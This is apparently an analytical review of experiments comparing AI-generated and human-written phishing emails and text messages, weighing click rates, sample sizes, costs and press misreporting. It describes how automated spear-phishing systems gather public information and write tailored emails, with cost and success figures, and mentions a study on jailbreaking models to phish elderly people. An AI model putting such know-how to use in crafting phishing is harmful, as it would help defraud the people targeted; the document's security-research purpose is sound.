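Microsoft's use of these results is the easiest to trace. The reference list of its October 2025 *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025) includes the preprint and repeats its finding that automated phishing can be up to 50 times more profitable. According to PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, the Microsoft report also gives click-through rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for "standard attempts". A short summary from Microsoft presents this as a 4.5-fold increase and places it beside figures from the company's own monitoring of fake accounts, so a reader could easily take it for something Microsoft had observed across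 its customers' mail.

"Standard attempts" is a fair description of the control email, but others changed the wording when they repeated it. PC Gamer's headline contrasts AI phishing with "human ones". WatchGuard's *AI-Generated Phishing Achieves a 54% Click Rate*, a post on a security company's blog, credits the figures to Microsoft's report rather than to the original experiment.

The security company CrowdStrike went further in *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks*, which attributes the same two figures to "a 2024 study" and says AI-generated emails vastly outperformed "human-crafted" phishing at 12%. The year and both percentages match the preprint. *Key Takeaways from the CrowdStrike Global Threat Report 2025* (2025), a summary of CrowdStrike's annual report by the law firm Morgan Lewis, repeats the claim, calling 12% the rate for "human-generated attempts"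 without naming a study. The 12% is the rate for the control email. People may well have written the spam it was based on, but the study tested skilled human writing in a separate group, and more than half of that group clicked.

In 2026, ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*, an article on a report by the software company Kaseya, still gave 54% and 12% as the click rates of AI-generated and standard phishing emails. These figures likely come from the 101-person study, but the article cites no source that would confirm it.

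The comparison provides little evidence about phishing in general because it is based on few people and few clicks. Of the 26 people who received automated emails, 14 clicked, compared with 3 of the 26 in the control group, who received one piece of edited spam. The automated emails' click rate was 4.7 times the control's, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 14. One more click in the control group would have reduced the ratio to 3.5, and one fewer would have raised it to 7. The email that the researchers wrote by hand also drew clicks at 4.7 times the control's rate.

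## Why did human-written messages win in the 7,700-person trial?

The 101-person study was too small to show whether a good model or a good expert did better. Czybik and colleagues ran a trial more than seventy times as large, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, and the human expert clearly won. Staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university, clicked on 24% of the spear-phishing emails written by a security researcher, but only about 10% of those written by language models. About 4% of recipients clicked on generic phishing emails, whether a person or a model had written them.

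Chance does not plausibly explain why the human-written emails did better. But one person wrote all of those emails, and a chain of small models wrote the automated ones. The paper's other main claim is that automated personalization almost tripled the click rate, but the increase is considerably smaller when comparing similar people.

### Who received which email

The researchers ran the trial as part of the university's compulsory phishing training, so employees could not opt out. These employees included researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. A week before the first phishing emails, everyone received a notice about the training that did not give the dates. It contained links to teaching material and a request to delete suspicious emails and not click on links, even if staff suspected an exercise. Over the following two weeks, the researchers sent each of the 7,741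 employees one email from a domain outside the university.

The web search found nothing about 3,731 employees, who received generic phishing. The researchers drew 100 employees at random from the 4,010 with some public information to receive human-written spear-phishing, and 600 to receive generic phishing. The remaining 3,310 received automated spear-phishing.

The trial used only one text for each kind of generic phishing. The human-written one asked staff to change their password for Nextcloud, the university's file-sharing service, and closely followed a template from earlier exercises. GPT-4o wrote three drafts for the AI-written one, and the researchers chose an invitation to a survey about communication within the university.

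| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate (delivered) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 3.3% to 5.1% |
| Generic, model-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.0% to 4.7% |
| Automated spear-phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4% to 11.5% |
| Human spear-phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 16.9% to 33.5% |

### An expert with seven minutes per email

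The human author was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing and security. For each target, the researcher had five minutes to gather information from five websites and two minutes to write. The researcher and the models used the same list of fictitious senders, so both wrote as plausible strangers from academic life, and on similar topics.

Unlike the experts in the 101-person study, this researcher wrote a separate email for each target, so one unusually good draft cannot explain the result. The researcher's emails beat the automated ones by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 22 points.

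Another expert might still have done better or worse, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that. Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018), in *Creative Persuasion*, studied how much human authors differ. They paid 105 online workers to write eight phishing emails each, then had 340 other people sort a mix of these and harmless emails. Authors who kept to certain strategies, such as imitating a notification or expressing a shared interest, did better overall than those who tried something different each time. The study didn't select authors for expertise, and it tested their emails in a simulation, so it can't show how much security experts would differ. It does show why one person's results are a weak basis for claims about human authors in general.

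The trial doesn't support Czybik and colleagues' description of the human emails as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. Seven minutes is a tight limit, since the same work took about 34 minutes by hand in the 101-person study. An expert with half an hour might get more than 24% of recipients to click, and so might a stronger model.

### Did personalization almost triple the clicks?

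The paper's introduction gives click rates of 3.9% for untargeted emails and 10.0% for automatically personalized ones. The researchers also report a 2.74-fold increase. That matches the click rate for all spear-phishing, including the human-written emails (354 of 3,276, or 10.8%), divided by the rate for all generic phishing (144 of 3,653, or 3.9%). The 24 clicks on the human author's emails therefore seem to have raised a figure that the paper presents as the benefit of using language models. BIFOLD reports a threefold effect at the top of its summary but a factor of 2.4 in the text, which is 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for human-written generic phishing.

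The 10.0% is also based on all emails sent (330 clicks from 3,310 emails), whereas the paper's other main click rates are based only on delivered emails. On delivered emails, the automated rate is slightly higher, at 10.4%.

Who received the emails matters much more. About 85% of the delivered generic emails went to employees with no public information, while everyone who received spear-phishing had some. Employees with public information clicked more often even when both groups got the same generic emails, at 5.9% (32 of 547) compared with 3.6% (112 of 3,106).

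Unused mailboxes may explain part of that difference. Delivery failed for 17% of the generic emails to people without public information and 9% of those to people with it. If the first group also had more mailboxes that accepted mail but nobody read, its click rate would be lower even if its members were just as cautious.

The fairest comparison is among people with public information, because they were randomly assigned a type of email. In this group, automated spear-phishing had a click rate of 10.4%, about 1.8 times the 5.9% rate for generic phishing (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 2.5). Personalization therefore added about 4.5 clicks per 100 delivered emails, compared with about 6 based on the paper's figures of 3.9% and 10.0%.

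Even the factor of 1.8 does not isolate the effect of personal details, because the emails also differed in pretext and apparent sender. The generic password request resembled emails that staff had already seen in training. Two training exercises in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other staff. The lower click rate of 4.1% in the new trial may mean that employees had learned to recognize the trick, though the researchers point out that holidays and inactive accounts could also have lowered it.

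Among people with public information, 6.8% clicked on the less familiar survey invitation (18 of 264), compared with 4.9% for the password request (14 of 283). Automated spear-phishing outperformed the survey invitation by a factor of 1.5, but the interval runs from just under 1 to 2.4, so there may have been no gain. An untailored conference invitation from one of the fictitious academics would have been a better control, because it would have differed from the automated emails mainly in its lack of personal details.

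### Why people with the most public information clicked least

The gain from personalization differed sharply between targets, which is not visible in the average. The difference appears when, within each of the three profile-length groups, people who received personalized messages are compared with those who received generic phishing.

| Target profile | Clicks on automated spear-phishing | Clicks on generic phishing |
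|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Personalized phishing outperformed generic phishing by about 7 percentage points among people with short profiles and 5 among those with medium ones. Among people with long profiles, who made up about a third of the targets, personalization had no detectable benefit. The gain was less than 1 point, with a confidence interval from 3 points worse than generic phishing to 4 points better.

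Greater caution is a less likely reason, because the rates for generic phishing were similar. A more likely reason is that the models wrote vaguer emails from richer material.

A survey by Francia and colleagues helps explain why vagueness would matter. They gave GPT-4o increasing amounts of information about 180 American employees, starting with only the workplace, then adding the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker's name and a shared project. With each step, participants rated the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and the odds that they would choose to open the link rose by 28%. Participants commented that details matching their role and routine made an email believable, while wrong or vague details made them suspicious.

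These percentages measure stated intentions, so they are weak evidence about real clicks. The participants had supplied the details themselves, so the model started with correct and relevant facts, whereas the software in Braunschweig had to find and condense the facts on its own. Both results can be true if extra information helps only when its useful parts reach the email intact.

### Where the human advantage may have come from

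Poor results with long profiles explain only a small part of the human lead. If the automated emails had done as well with people who had long profiles as with everyone else, their overall click rate would have been 12.4% instead of 10.4%, narrowing the 14-point gap by 2 points. Even among people with short profiles, the automated emails' click rate was only about half the human author's overall rate.

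The trial's design makes some other explanations unlikely. The human author's targets were a random sample of the people with public information, so they should not have been much easier to deceive. The human author and the software used the same fictitious senders. The software cut off very long web pages, but about 97% of the 20,050 pages it read fit in full.

A more promising explanation is that the human author could read the original web pages, while the model that wrote the emails saw only a profile that other models had condensed from them. Czybik and colleagues say that the human author had exactly the same information as the models, but this is true only of the models that read the pages to produce the profile.

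The researcher, by contrast, read the pages directly and could pick out the one fact that made a good pretext. For example, if the botanic garden's website mentions that Mara Lind is looking for partners to test a new seed-drying cabinet, a person might build the whole email around that. A profile might record only an interest in seed storage, and the writing model couldn't recover the detail.

The models' small size probably contributed. The model that extracted facts had 3 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), and those that wrote the profiles and emails had 14 billion. The team chose them partly for speed. The evidence on whether larger models would have helped is mixed. Larger models extracted facts only slightly better in a test on 100 addresses, but ChatGPT's profiles were clearly better in the team's informal trial.

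The writing step may have been less of a handicap. The team had trained the writing model further on emails from GPT-4o, and chose it after ten colleagues rated samples from several models without knowing which model had written them. But the human author and the automated system differed in both research and writing, so it's impossible to tell from the click rates which difference mattered more. A further trial could test this by having the human author write from the models' profiles and the writing model work from the human author's notes. If the human author still got clicks from about 24% of recipients, the advantage would lie mainly in the writing.

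Recipients' own accounts can't settle the question either, because only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed the follow-up survey.

### A thousand targets or one

The researcher took 700 minutes to write 100 emails and got 24 clicks. The automated system took about 50 hours on one graphics processor to prepare emails for 4,010 people, or about 45 seconds each. At that rate, it could write about 930 emails in 700 minutes. If 10.0% of recipients clicked, it would get about 93 clicks, nearly four times as many as the researcher.

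Those 930 emails would cost about $28, at about 3 cents each. The researchers based the 3-cent price on about $100 to rent the processor, at $2 an hour, and $20 for web searches. Elsewhere they give a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, or 4.5 cents each. Neither figure includes the work of building the system or reading every email before it went out. But an attacker could double the output by renting a second processor, while a second expert would be harder to find. The researcher would have to finish each email, including the research for it, in under two minutes to get as many clicks per hour as one processor.

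All this assumes that every click is equally useful to the attacker. Suppose the attacker needs Mara Lind's account because only she can approve shipments from the seed collection. Clicks from 93 other people wouldn't help. If Lind were as likely to click as the average target in the trial, a human-written email would have a 24% chance of success and an automated one 10%. Saving seven minutes would hardly justify giving up more than half the chance. The attacker could send her several automated emails, but each would give her another opportunity to become suspicious. The trial can't show how the chances would add up, because each person received only one email.

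Heiding and colleagues make a similar exception to their economic model, in which full automation always earns the most per hour. Their example is the 2016 spear-phishing attack on John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. The attackers had one target and aimed to cause disruption.

For an attacker who wants money from a fixed list of people, the choice depends on what a click is worth. A human-written email raises the chance of a click by 14 percentage points but takes seven minutes of skilled work. At the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, that time costs about $4, so the human email pays for itself only if a click is worth nearly $29. In Heiding and colleagues' middle case, a click is worth an average of $3.20, so automation is clearly better. At their global average wage of $2.25 an hour, the threshold falls to about $1.70, and the human email would be worthwhile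 even for ordinary targets. However, few people with a senior researcher's skills would work for that wage.

Some attackers need any one account within an organization. If recipients decide independently, the chance of at least one click from *n* emails is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the click rate. Ten human-written emails would give a chance of about 94% and take 70 minutes of an expert's time. An automated campaign would need about 27 emails to reach the same chance, which would take 20 minutes of computing and cost less than a dollar. But it would also put the attack in front of 17 more people, any of whom might report it.

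### Why the two studies gave different results

| | 101-person study | Braunschweig trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Volunteers who expected targeted marketing | Staff who had received notice of phishing training |
| Starting information | Affiliation and field, stated by each participant | Work email address |
| Models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Small models on the researchers' own hardware |
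| Human spear-phishing | One text shared by 24 people | 100 individual texts |
| Click rate, automated | 54% | 10% |
| Click rate, human | 54% | 24% |

The tie in the smaller study may not conflict with the human lead in the larger one, because the experts may have had a real advantage that a sample of 50 people was too small to show. The tie was compatible with a true difference of up to 28 points in the experts' favour, twice the lead in Braunschweig. In Braunschweig, the odds of a click (the number of people who clicked divided by the number who did not) were 2.8 times as high for the human emails as for the automated ones. The same ratio in the smaller study was 1.0, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.1, which includes the Braunschweig figure.

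The automated emails got clicks from 54% of recipients in one study and 10% in the other, a difference that chance cannot explain. The warning to staff is an obvious possible explanation, and an earlier experiment gives some idea of how much a warning can do. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, sent simulated phishing emails to 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, who did not know about the experiment. About a third of the control group clicked. The click rate was 7 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a fifth, among employees who had received three emails about the dangers of phishing in the preceding weeks.

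If the warning in Braunschweig also prevented a fifth of clicks, the automated emails' click rate would have been about 13% without it. Even adding the full 7 points gives only about 17%. A notice about phishing training may put people more on guard than general information does, but it would have had to prevent four out of five clicks to explain the whole gap. The volunteers' expectation of tailored marketing, the more capable models and the better starting information probably all contributed too. Neither team varied any of these, so their data can't show how much each one mattered.

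BIFOLD argues that the warning, the earlier security training and the simple models all suggest a larger true effect. This is reasonable for the click rate itself, but it doesn't necessarily apply to the ratio between personalized and generic phishing, because a warning can lower both rates. Earlier training had used emails much like the generic password request, so it may have reduced clicks on that email the most and made personalization look more effective than it would elsewhere.

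The warning is also a poor explanation for why the human-written messages won, since their recipients had been warned too. It could explain the result only if warned readers noticed flaws in model-written emails that unsuspecting readers overlook, and neither study tested that.

Two differences could explain why the human author won in Braunschweig when the experts had only tied. The experts used a shared text, which kept them from using facts about individuals, and the Braunschweig trial used weaker models. If the shared text held the experts back, individual emails from them should have drawn clicks from more than 54% of the volunteers. Stronger models should bring the automated click rate in Braunschweig closer to 24% if weak models held automation back. Neither team tested the prediction about its own trial. ChatGPT's better profiles are some evidence that the models mattered, but the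 Braunschweig team never used those profiles to write emails to staff.

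## What do other comparisons and newer models show?

Two more experiments compared people with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In one, an email designed by experts drew more than twice as many clicks as GPT-4's. In the other, GPT-4 did slightly better than university students. Both experiments were much smaller than the Braunschweig trial, but their opposite results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on who the human authors are.

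### Text messages tailored to 25 people

Francia, Hansen and colleagues at Brigham Young University (BYU) compared messages by GPT-4 and students in *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024; revised journal version August 2026). The 25 targets had told the researchers about their job, their hobbies and something they had recently posted about on social media. For each target, GPT-4 wrote six text messages and students wrote six, two on each topic, following the same short instructions.

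Each target sorted 12 printed messages from most to least likely to make them click, then marked the point above which they would intend to click. The targets received no messages on their phones, so "success" in this study means a stated intention to click. They placed 42 of the 150 GPT-4 messages (28%) and 32 of the 150 student messages (21%) above their mark.

The difference of 6.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's favour. The average ranks were almost the same, 6.4 for GPT-4's messages and 6.6 for the students', on a scale from 1 (most convincing) to 12 (least convincing). The 300 judgements came from only 25 people, 15 of them connected with the university, and a trusting person will mark many messages from either source. The researchers calculate that a study of this kind would need about 100 targets to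 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.7 points, and about 165 for a difference of 5 points.

The human-written messages came from 99 undergraduates who had received some teaching on phishing. Each wrote up to four messages in about 15 minutes, for extra credit. The researchers, who included two cybersecurity professors, rejected about a third of the 363 messages as incomplete or unusable and chose at random from the rest. This removed the worst messages, but the remaining ones were still written by non-experts who had about four minutes for each.

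The links may have put the students at a disadvantage. Of the students, 71% typed a placeholder instead of a web address, and the researchers replaced it with a shortened link. Only one GPT-4 message needed this, and ten of the 25 targets said shortened links worried them. GPT-4's messages were also about 100 characters longer, and targets were more willing to click on longer messages. After the researchers adjusted for topic and length, GPT-4's advantage in the odds of an intended click shrank from 43% to 16%. On the other hand, two thirds of GPT-4's messages contained emojis, compared with 2% of the students', and six targets said emojis made a message less believable.

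A message's topic made a larger difference than its author. Targets would have clicked on 38% of the messages about their job, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media posts.

### Could the targets recognize the machine?

After the sorting, the researchers told the targets that an AI had written at least one of the messages and asked them to pick out the AI-written ones. The targets were right about 156 of the 300 messages (52%, with an interval from 45% to 59%), which is no better than guessing.

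A simple statistical classifier could still tell the two kinds of message apart. Trained on the messages to 20 of the targets and tested on those to the other five, it identified the author correctly about 89% of the time, even after the researchers had removed emojis, made the links uniform and cut the messages to equal length. On the original messages, the rule "an emoji means AI" would have been right about 82% of the time. Few targets thought of emojis as a clue, and some of those who did took them as a sign of a human author because they doubted that an AI could use them.

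The 52% therefore depends on what these people knew about machine writing. According to the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026), the study began around September 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots. People who now read such text every day might do better, though text from newer models might also be harder to recognize.

### How a stated intention became a click

Press reports in September 2026 made the result sound much firmer. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported that people are more likely to fall for AI-generated scams than for human-written ones, and that AI messages "fooled people" about 28% of the time. The journal article concludes that the study establishes neither that GPT-4 was better nor that the two were equal. The press's stronger claim does have some basis in the researchers' own work, because their earlier abstract, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear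 Phishing SMS Attacks*, described model-written messages as often more convincing.

Both news outlets add that AI matched or outperformed humans in generating a click about 80% of the time. The article's figures give 72%, because GPT-4's messages did better with 12 of the 25 targets and equally well with six. If ties are also counted for the students, their messages matched or outperformed GPT-4's with 13 of the 25 targets, or 52%. The Daily Herald mentions that recipients ranked the messages, but a reader would still assume that someone had clicked.

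KSL also reports that people are 2.3 times more likely to click on a message that mentions a coworker than on one from a generic organization. This number probably comes from the same university's survey of 180 employees, in which Francia and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.29 between emails based on the most information and those based on the least. An odds ratio can be much larger than a ratio of probabilities. Participants, again only stating their intentions, chose to open the link in 43.0% of the emails based on the most information and 31.9% of those based on the least, which is about 1.3 times as often.

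### GPT-4 against an expert's rules in 2023

The older experiment did measure clicks. For *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent emails in 2023 to 112 people recruited mainly at universities. All the emails concerned Starbucks, and most offered a gift card. The control group received an existing phishing email, and a second group received one written by GPT-4. The third group received an email that the researchers wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules from Vishwanath's book on phishing. The rules require that an email look credible, suit the recipient's habits and work in the way the recipient expects. The fourth group received a GPT-4 email that the researchers had improved with the same rules.

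| Email | Click rate, all participants | Click rate, active participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Expert rules | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with expert rules | 43% | 81% |

The second column leaves out about 35 people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up message. As in the 101-person study, this may exclude people who read the email and distrusted it, so the first column is safer. The choice of column matters most for the combined method, which did 26 points worse than human experts among all participants. Heiding and colleagues' conclusion that it performed as well as or better than the experts is true only among active participants.

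GPT-4 alone trailed the expert email by 39 points. With about 28 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 15 to 63 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison is between a carefully designed human email and one from a model given minimal guidance. The expert email had the recipient's name, the university, a logo and a button. GPT-4 wrote its email from a one-sentence request and did not mention the recipients' university, though small changes to the request were enough to make it include the university.

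The click rates were probably inflated. Participants had joined the study in return for a gift card, and the emails offered one, with a footer explaining that they came from a research study and not from Starbucks. A click is therefore weak evidence that someone was deceived. Anyone who didn't click also received the same email again three days later. All four groups had the same footer and repeat email, so the comparison between them is less affected.

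### How much of the progress is real?

A year later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's emails tied with the expert email in the 101-person study. In the study's preprint, Heiding and colleagues treat this change as a significant improvement in AI models. They use a straight line to project the models' 2025 performance and say that models will soon surpass human experts.

The gap in click rates between the model's and experts' emails fell from 39 points among all participants to zero. But the model's click rate rose by only 24 points, from 30% to 54%. The other 15 points came from a fall in the expert email's click rate, from 69% to 54%, which better models can't explain. The 2024 emails also offered research work instead of a gift card. Claude had a profile of each recipient and long, carefully tested instructions, while GPT-4 had neither. A better model may account for some of the 24-point rise, but so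 may better instructions and individual tailoring.

The preprint's second piece of evidence is that the share of AI-written emails in which the researchers would have changed nothing rose from 25% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The 2023 figure may come from only four emails. The shares at each grade that year, from best to worst, were 25%, 0%, 0%, 50% and 25%, all multiples of 25%, and the researchers used four GPT-4 emails in 2023 to test whether models could recognize phishing. If there were four, only one needed no changes, and the 95% interval around the 25% runs from about 5% to 70%. The 71% corresponds to 36 of 51 emails. If the true share had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would still arise about one time in ten, according to Fisher's exact test.

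The researchers graded the emails themselves, and the grades also depended on when they did so. They graded half of the 2024 emails after the experiment had ended. In the human-in-the-loop group, where they had to decide whether to edit each email before sending it, they left the text unchanged in only 52% of cases. The overall figure was 71%, so they must have found nothing to change in nearly 90% of the emails they graded afterwards, although the same system had written both sets.

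A straight line is also a poor way to predict such a measure. Any two points fit a line, and extending the rise from 25% to 71% by another year gives an impossible 117%.

The four experiments that compare a model's messages with tailored messages written by humans show no clear trend either. In the table, "ratio" is the model's rate divided by the human rate.

| Experiment | Model | Human authors | Model's rate | Human rate | Ratio |
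|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards, 112 people | GPT-4 | Experts, one email for the group | 30% | 69% | 0.4 |
| Text messages, 25 people | GPT-4 | Students, about 4 minutes per message | 28% (stated intention) | 21% (stated intention) | 1.3 |
| 101-person study | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Experts, one email for the group | 54% | 54% | 1.0 |
| Braunschweig trial | Small models | One expert, 7 minutes per email | 10% | 24% | 0.4 |

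GPT-4 has the highest ratio and also shares the lowest with Braunschweig's small models. It was compared with experts who had carefully designed an email in one case and with hurried students in the other, and the measures also differed. Unless researchers keep the human side constant, they can't attribute a change in the ratio from one year to the next to the models.

### Trials that answer a narrower question

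Some researchers send the same model-written email to a whole workforce. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, tested model-written phishing against organizations, along with "quishing", which uses QR codes in place of links. Such trials can reach enough people to measure a click rate precisely. In the Braunschweig trial, Czybik and colleagues delivered two generic emails, one written by a human and one by a model, to more than 3,600 people in all. The interval for the difference in click rate runs from about 1.6 points in the human text's favour to 0.9 in the model's. This is much better evidence of a tie than the 101-person study offers, but it covers only two texts, which used different pretexts. Generic emails also can't show whether a model can research a person and use what it finds.

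Other studies test personalization but don't include a human expert for comparison. In an Italian thesis, Maroni (2026) built a system that identifies the owner of an email address, collects public information about that person and writes an email. The experiment compares these emails with a generic phishing message, so it can show the value of personalization but not whether a person would have used the same information better. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports a small test of AI-written emails on volunteers, who knew the study was about emails and may have been more careful than usual.

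Security companies have also run their own comparisons. IBM's X-Force team compared emails from a GPT model with emails from its own specialists, and Heiding and colleagues describe the result as a slight win for the humans. IBM sells security services and stands to gain from either result, because a win for the model makes the threat look urgent and a win for the specialists advertises their skill. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than an independent trial, even though its result agrees with the 2023 study.

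A single message is also a limited test of a model that can hold a conversation. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which a scammer builds trust before making a request. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human and were more likely to do what it asked.

### What can old results show about current models?

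The main trials, including those published recently, all used models from 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The text-message study came out in August 2026 but tested GPT-4, and the survey of 180 employees came out a month later but tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Experiments with people are slow because researchers need ethical approval, volunteers and, in some designs, human-written messages for each volunteer. The BYU team couldn't easily add more targets because each one needed human-written messages. They also decided against having a newer model rewrite the messages, since that would have tested a different model.

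Simulated targets are a faster alternative. In their preprint, Heiding and colleagues had five models write 50 emails each to invented people. They added the AI-written emails from the experiment, nine emails by human experts and 53 ordinary phishing emails, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious each one looked. Claude flagged every AI-written and expert email. It missed ten of the 363 emails, all of them ordinary phishing.

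The human participants did the opposite, clicking far more often on the expert and AI-written emails than on the edited spam. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Claude knew to look for suspicious features and the tests did not use all the same emails. But the contrast is still a good reason not to use a model's judgment of an email in place of data on whether people click. When a laboratory or government reports how well a new model manipulates its targets, readers first need to know whether those targets were people.

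Stronger models would probably be better at researching targets, a step where the small models in Braunschweig lost useful details. Better writing may help less, because more polished sentences would not have persuaded people in the 101-person study who never read the email, had no interest in the offer or distrusted the sender's address.

Since 2024, employees have also heard more about AI-written phishing, and human experts can use AI for their own research. Mail filters may now use models, and newer models may refuse more of an attacker's requests. Neither the 54% tie nor the expert's lead in Braunschweig is therefore evidence of how models and experts compare in late 2026.

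In a direct test, researchers would give an old model and a new one the same information about employees of one organization, assign the recipients at random and send all the emails in the same week. Several experts would write individual emails to a third group. Researchers would need about 680 recipients for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 10% to 15% between the two. The Braunschweig team sent automated spear-phishing to nearly five times that many people.

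## Does a message work better when it seems to come from a colleague or superior?

Both main trials used plausible strangers as senders, so their click rates don't measure the effect of an email that seems to come from someone the recipient knows. An experiment from before language models suggests that a familiar sender makes a very large difference. More recently, a university sent its staff emails in the names of their real supervisors, and GPT-4's text worked about as well as a human's. But GPT-4 had no information about the supervisors, so nobody has yet tested how well a model can imitate a particular colleague.

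### Friends and strangers in 2005

The clearest evidence on familiar senders is more than twenty years old. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Social Phishing*, tested students aged 18 to 24 at Indiana University. They identified friendships from public social network pages and matched the names with the university's address book. They sent 487 students an email forged to look as if it came from a friend, and sent 94 others the same message from an invented person with a university address.

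The link led to a page that asked for the student's university login but had a web address clearly unconnected with the university. The researchers counted a success only if the student entered a valid username and password, which they checked against the university's login system without storing them. This is a much stricter measure than counting clicks, as the two main trials did.

Of the students whose email seemed to come from a friend, 349 (72%) gave away a valid login, compared with 15 (16%) of those who heard from the stranger. The gap is 56 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 47 to 64). Both groups received the same text, so better writing or richer detail can't explain it. The researchers suspect that the stranger's university address raised that email's success rate, in which case an email from a complete outsider would have fooled even fewer students.

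After logging in, students saw a false notice that the server was busy and that they should try again later. Many did, and a few entered their passwords more than 80 times.

The 72% rate can't be assumed to hold in an ordinary office. The researchers chose students who had disclosed a lot about themselves online, because they wanted typical phishing victims rather than typical students. Many participants also didn't know that anyone could forge a sender's address, and afterwards insisted that the researchers must have broken into their email accounts. Employees with years of phishing training should be harder to fool.

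Men's responses also depended on the apparent sender's gender. Men gave up their logins in response to 68% of emails that seemed to come from a female friend, but only 53% of those that seemed to come from a male friend. For women the rates were almost the same, at 76% for female friends and 78% for male friends.

### Does rank help?

In 2004 the US Military Academy at West Point sent its cadets an email from an invented colonel about a problem with their grade report. According to IT World Canada's *Human error ranked top security worry*, 512 cadets received the email and more than 80% clicked the link in it. The 2007 published version of *Social Phishing* reports that 400 cadets received it and 80% clicked.

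EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness* describes the exercise as a proof of concept for raising awareness. The exercise is weak evidence about the effect of rank, because a problem with a grade would worry a cadet no matter who reported it. To measure the effect of the colonel's rank, the academy would have needed a second group who received the same email from someone without rank.

*Social engineering and organisational dependencies in phishing* reports on a much larger field test, a simulated attack on 56,000 people at a multinational financial organization. The researchers wrote five emails that used three of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, singly and in combination. The principles were social proof (people do what others around them do), authority and scarcity. Social proof worked best, followed by authority and then scarcity.

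Staff may therefore respond more readily to a hint that their colleagues have already done something than to an instruction from someone in authority. However, the test used only five emails to rank three principles. It also compared the kinds of appeal emails make rather than who seemed to have sent them, and an email can invoke authority even when it seems to come from an unknown administrator rather than a supervisor.

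### A supervisor's name on a model's text

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, came closest to testing a model in the role of a known superior. They worked with the security team of a large American public university, which sent lateral phishing to 9,129 employees, including student workers. GPT-4 wrote half of the texts and a communications professional wrote the other half, following the same instructions. There were three apparent senders, each with its own topic:

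- the recipient's own supervisor, who wanted information about professional development
- a university events address, which took reservations for glasses to watch a solar eclipse
- an employee the recipient did not know, who offered a remote job

Each employee received one email. The security team could insert details such as employees' names, and it let the emails past the mail filters. The emails therefore resembled those an attacker could send after taking over a mailbox inside the university. The rates below are shares of all recipients.

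| Apparent sender | Author | Recipients | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Human | 1,541 | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor | GPT-4 | 1,490 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Events address | Human | 1,591 | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Events address | GPT-4 | 1,479 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Unfamiliar employee | Human | 1,520 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Unfamiliar employee | GPT-4 | 1,508 | 4.8% | 0.9% |

"Entered data" means the recipient typed something into the linked page, such as login details. The security team didn't store what people typed, so, unlike the Indiana researchers, it couldn't tell how many passwords were genuine.

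When the email was sent in the supervisor's name, the human's text and GPT-4's had about the same click rate. The groups were large enough to give a fairly narrow 95% interval for the difference, from about 3 percentage points in the human's favour to about 3 in GPT-4's. The interval in the 101-person study was about nine times as wide. GPT-4 did clearly better only with the eclipse email, where its click rate was 3.7 points higher (interval 1.7 to 5.7).

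Across all three topics, 12.2% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails and 10.9% on the human's. Bethany and colleagues mark this difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic of 1.84 is below the usual threshold of 1.96, and the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero.

### What a shared template can and can't show

The tie is between two shared texts, so it has the same weakness as the single expert email in the 101-person study. The researchers also edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, degree of personalization and urgency. This made the comparison fairer in one way, but also made the texts more alike and a tie more likely.

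The instructions called for generic emails, which is a more serious limit for the question of impersonation. GPT-4 wrote a note that any supervisor might send to any employee, and the security team supplied the real supervisor's identity. The model didn't have to work out what a particular supervisor would ask of a particular employee, or how the two usually write to each other.

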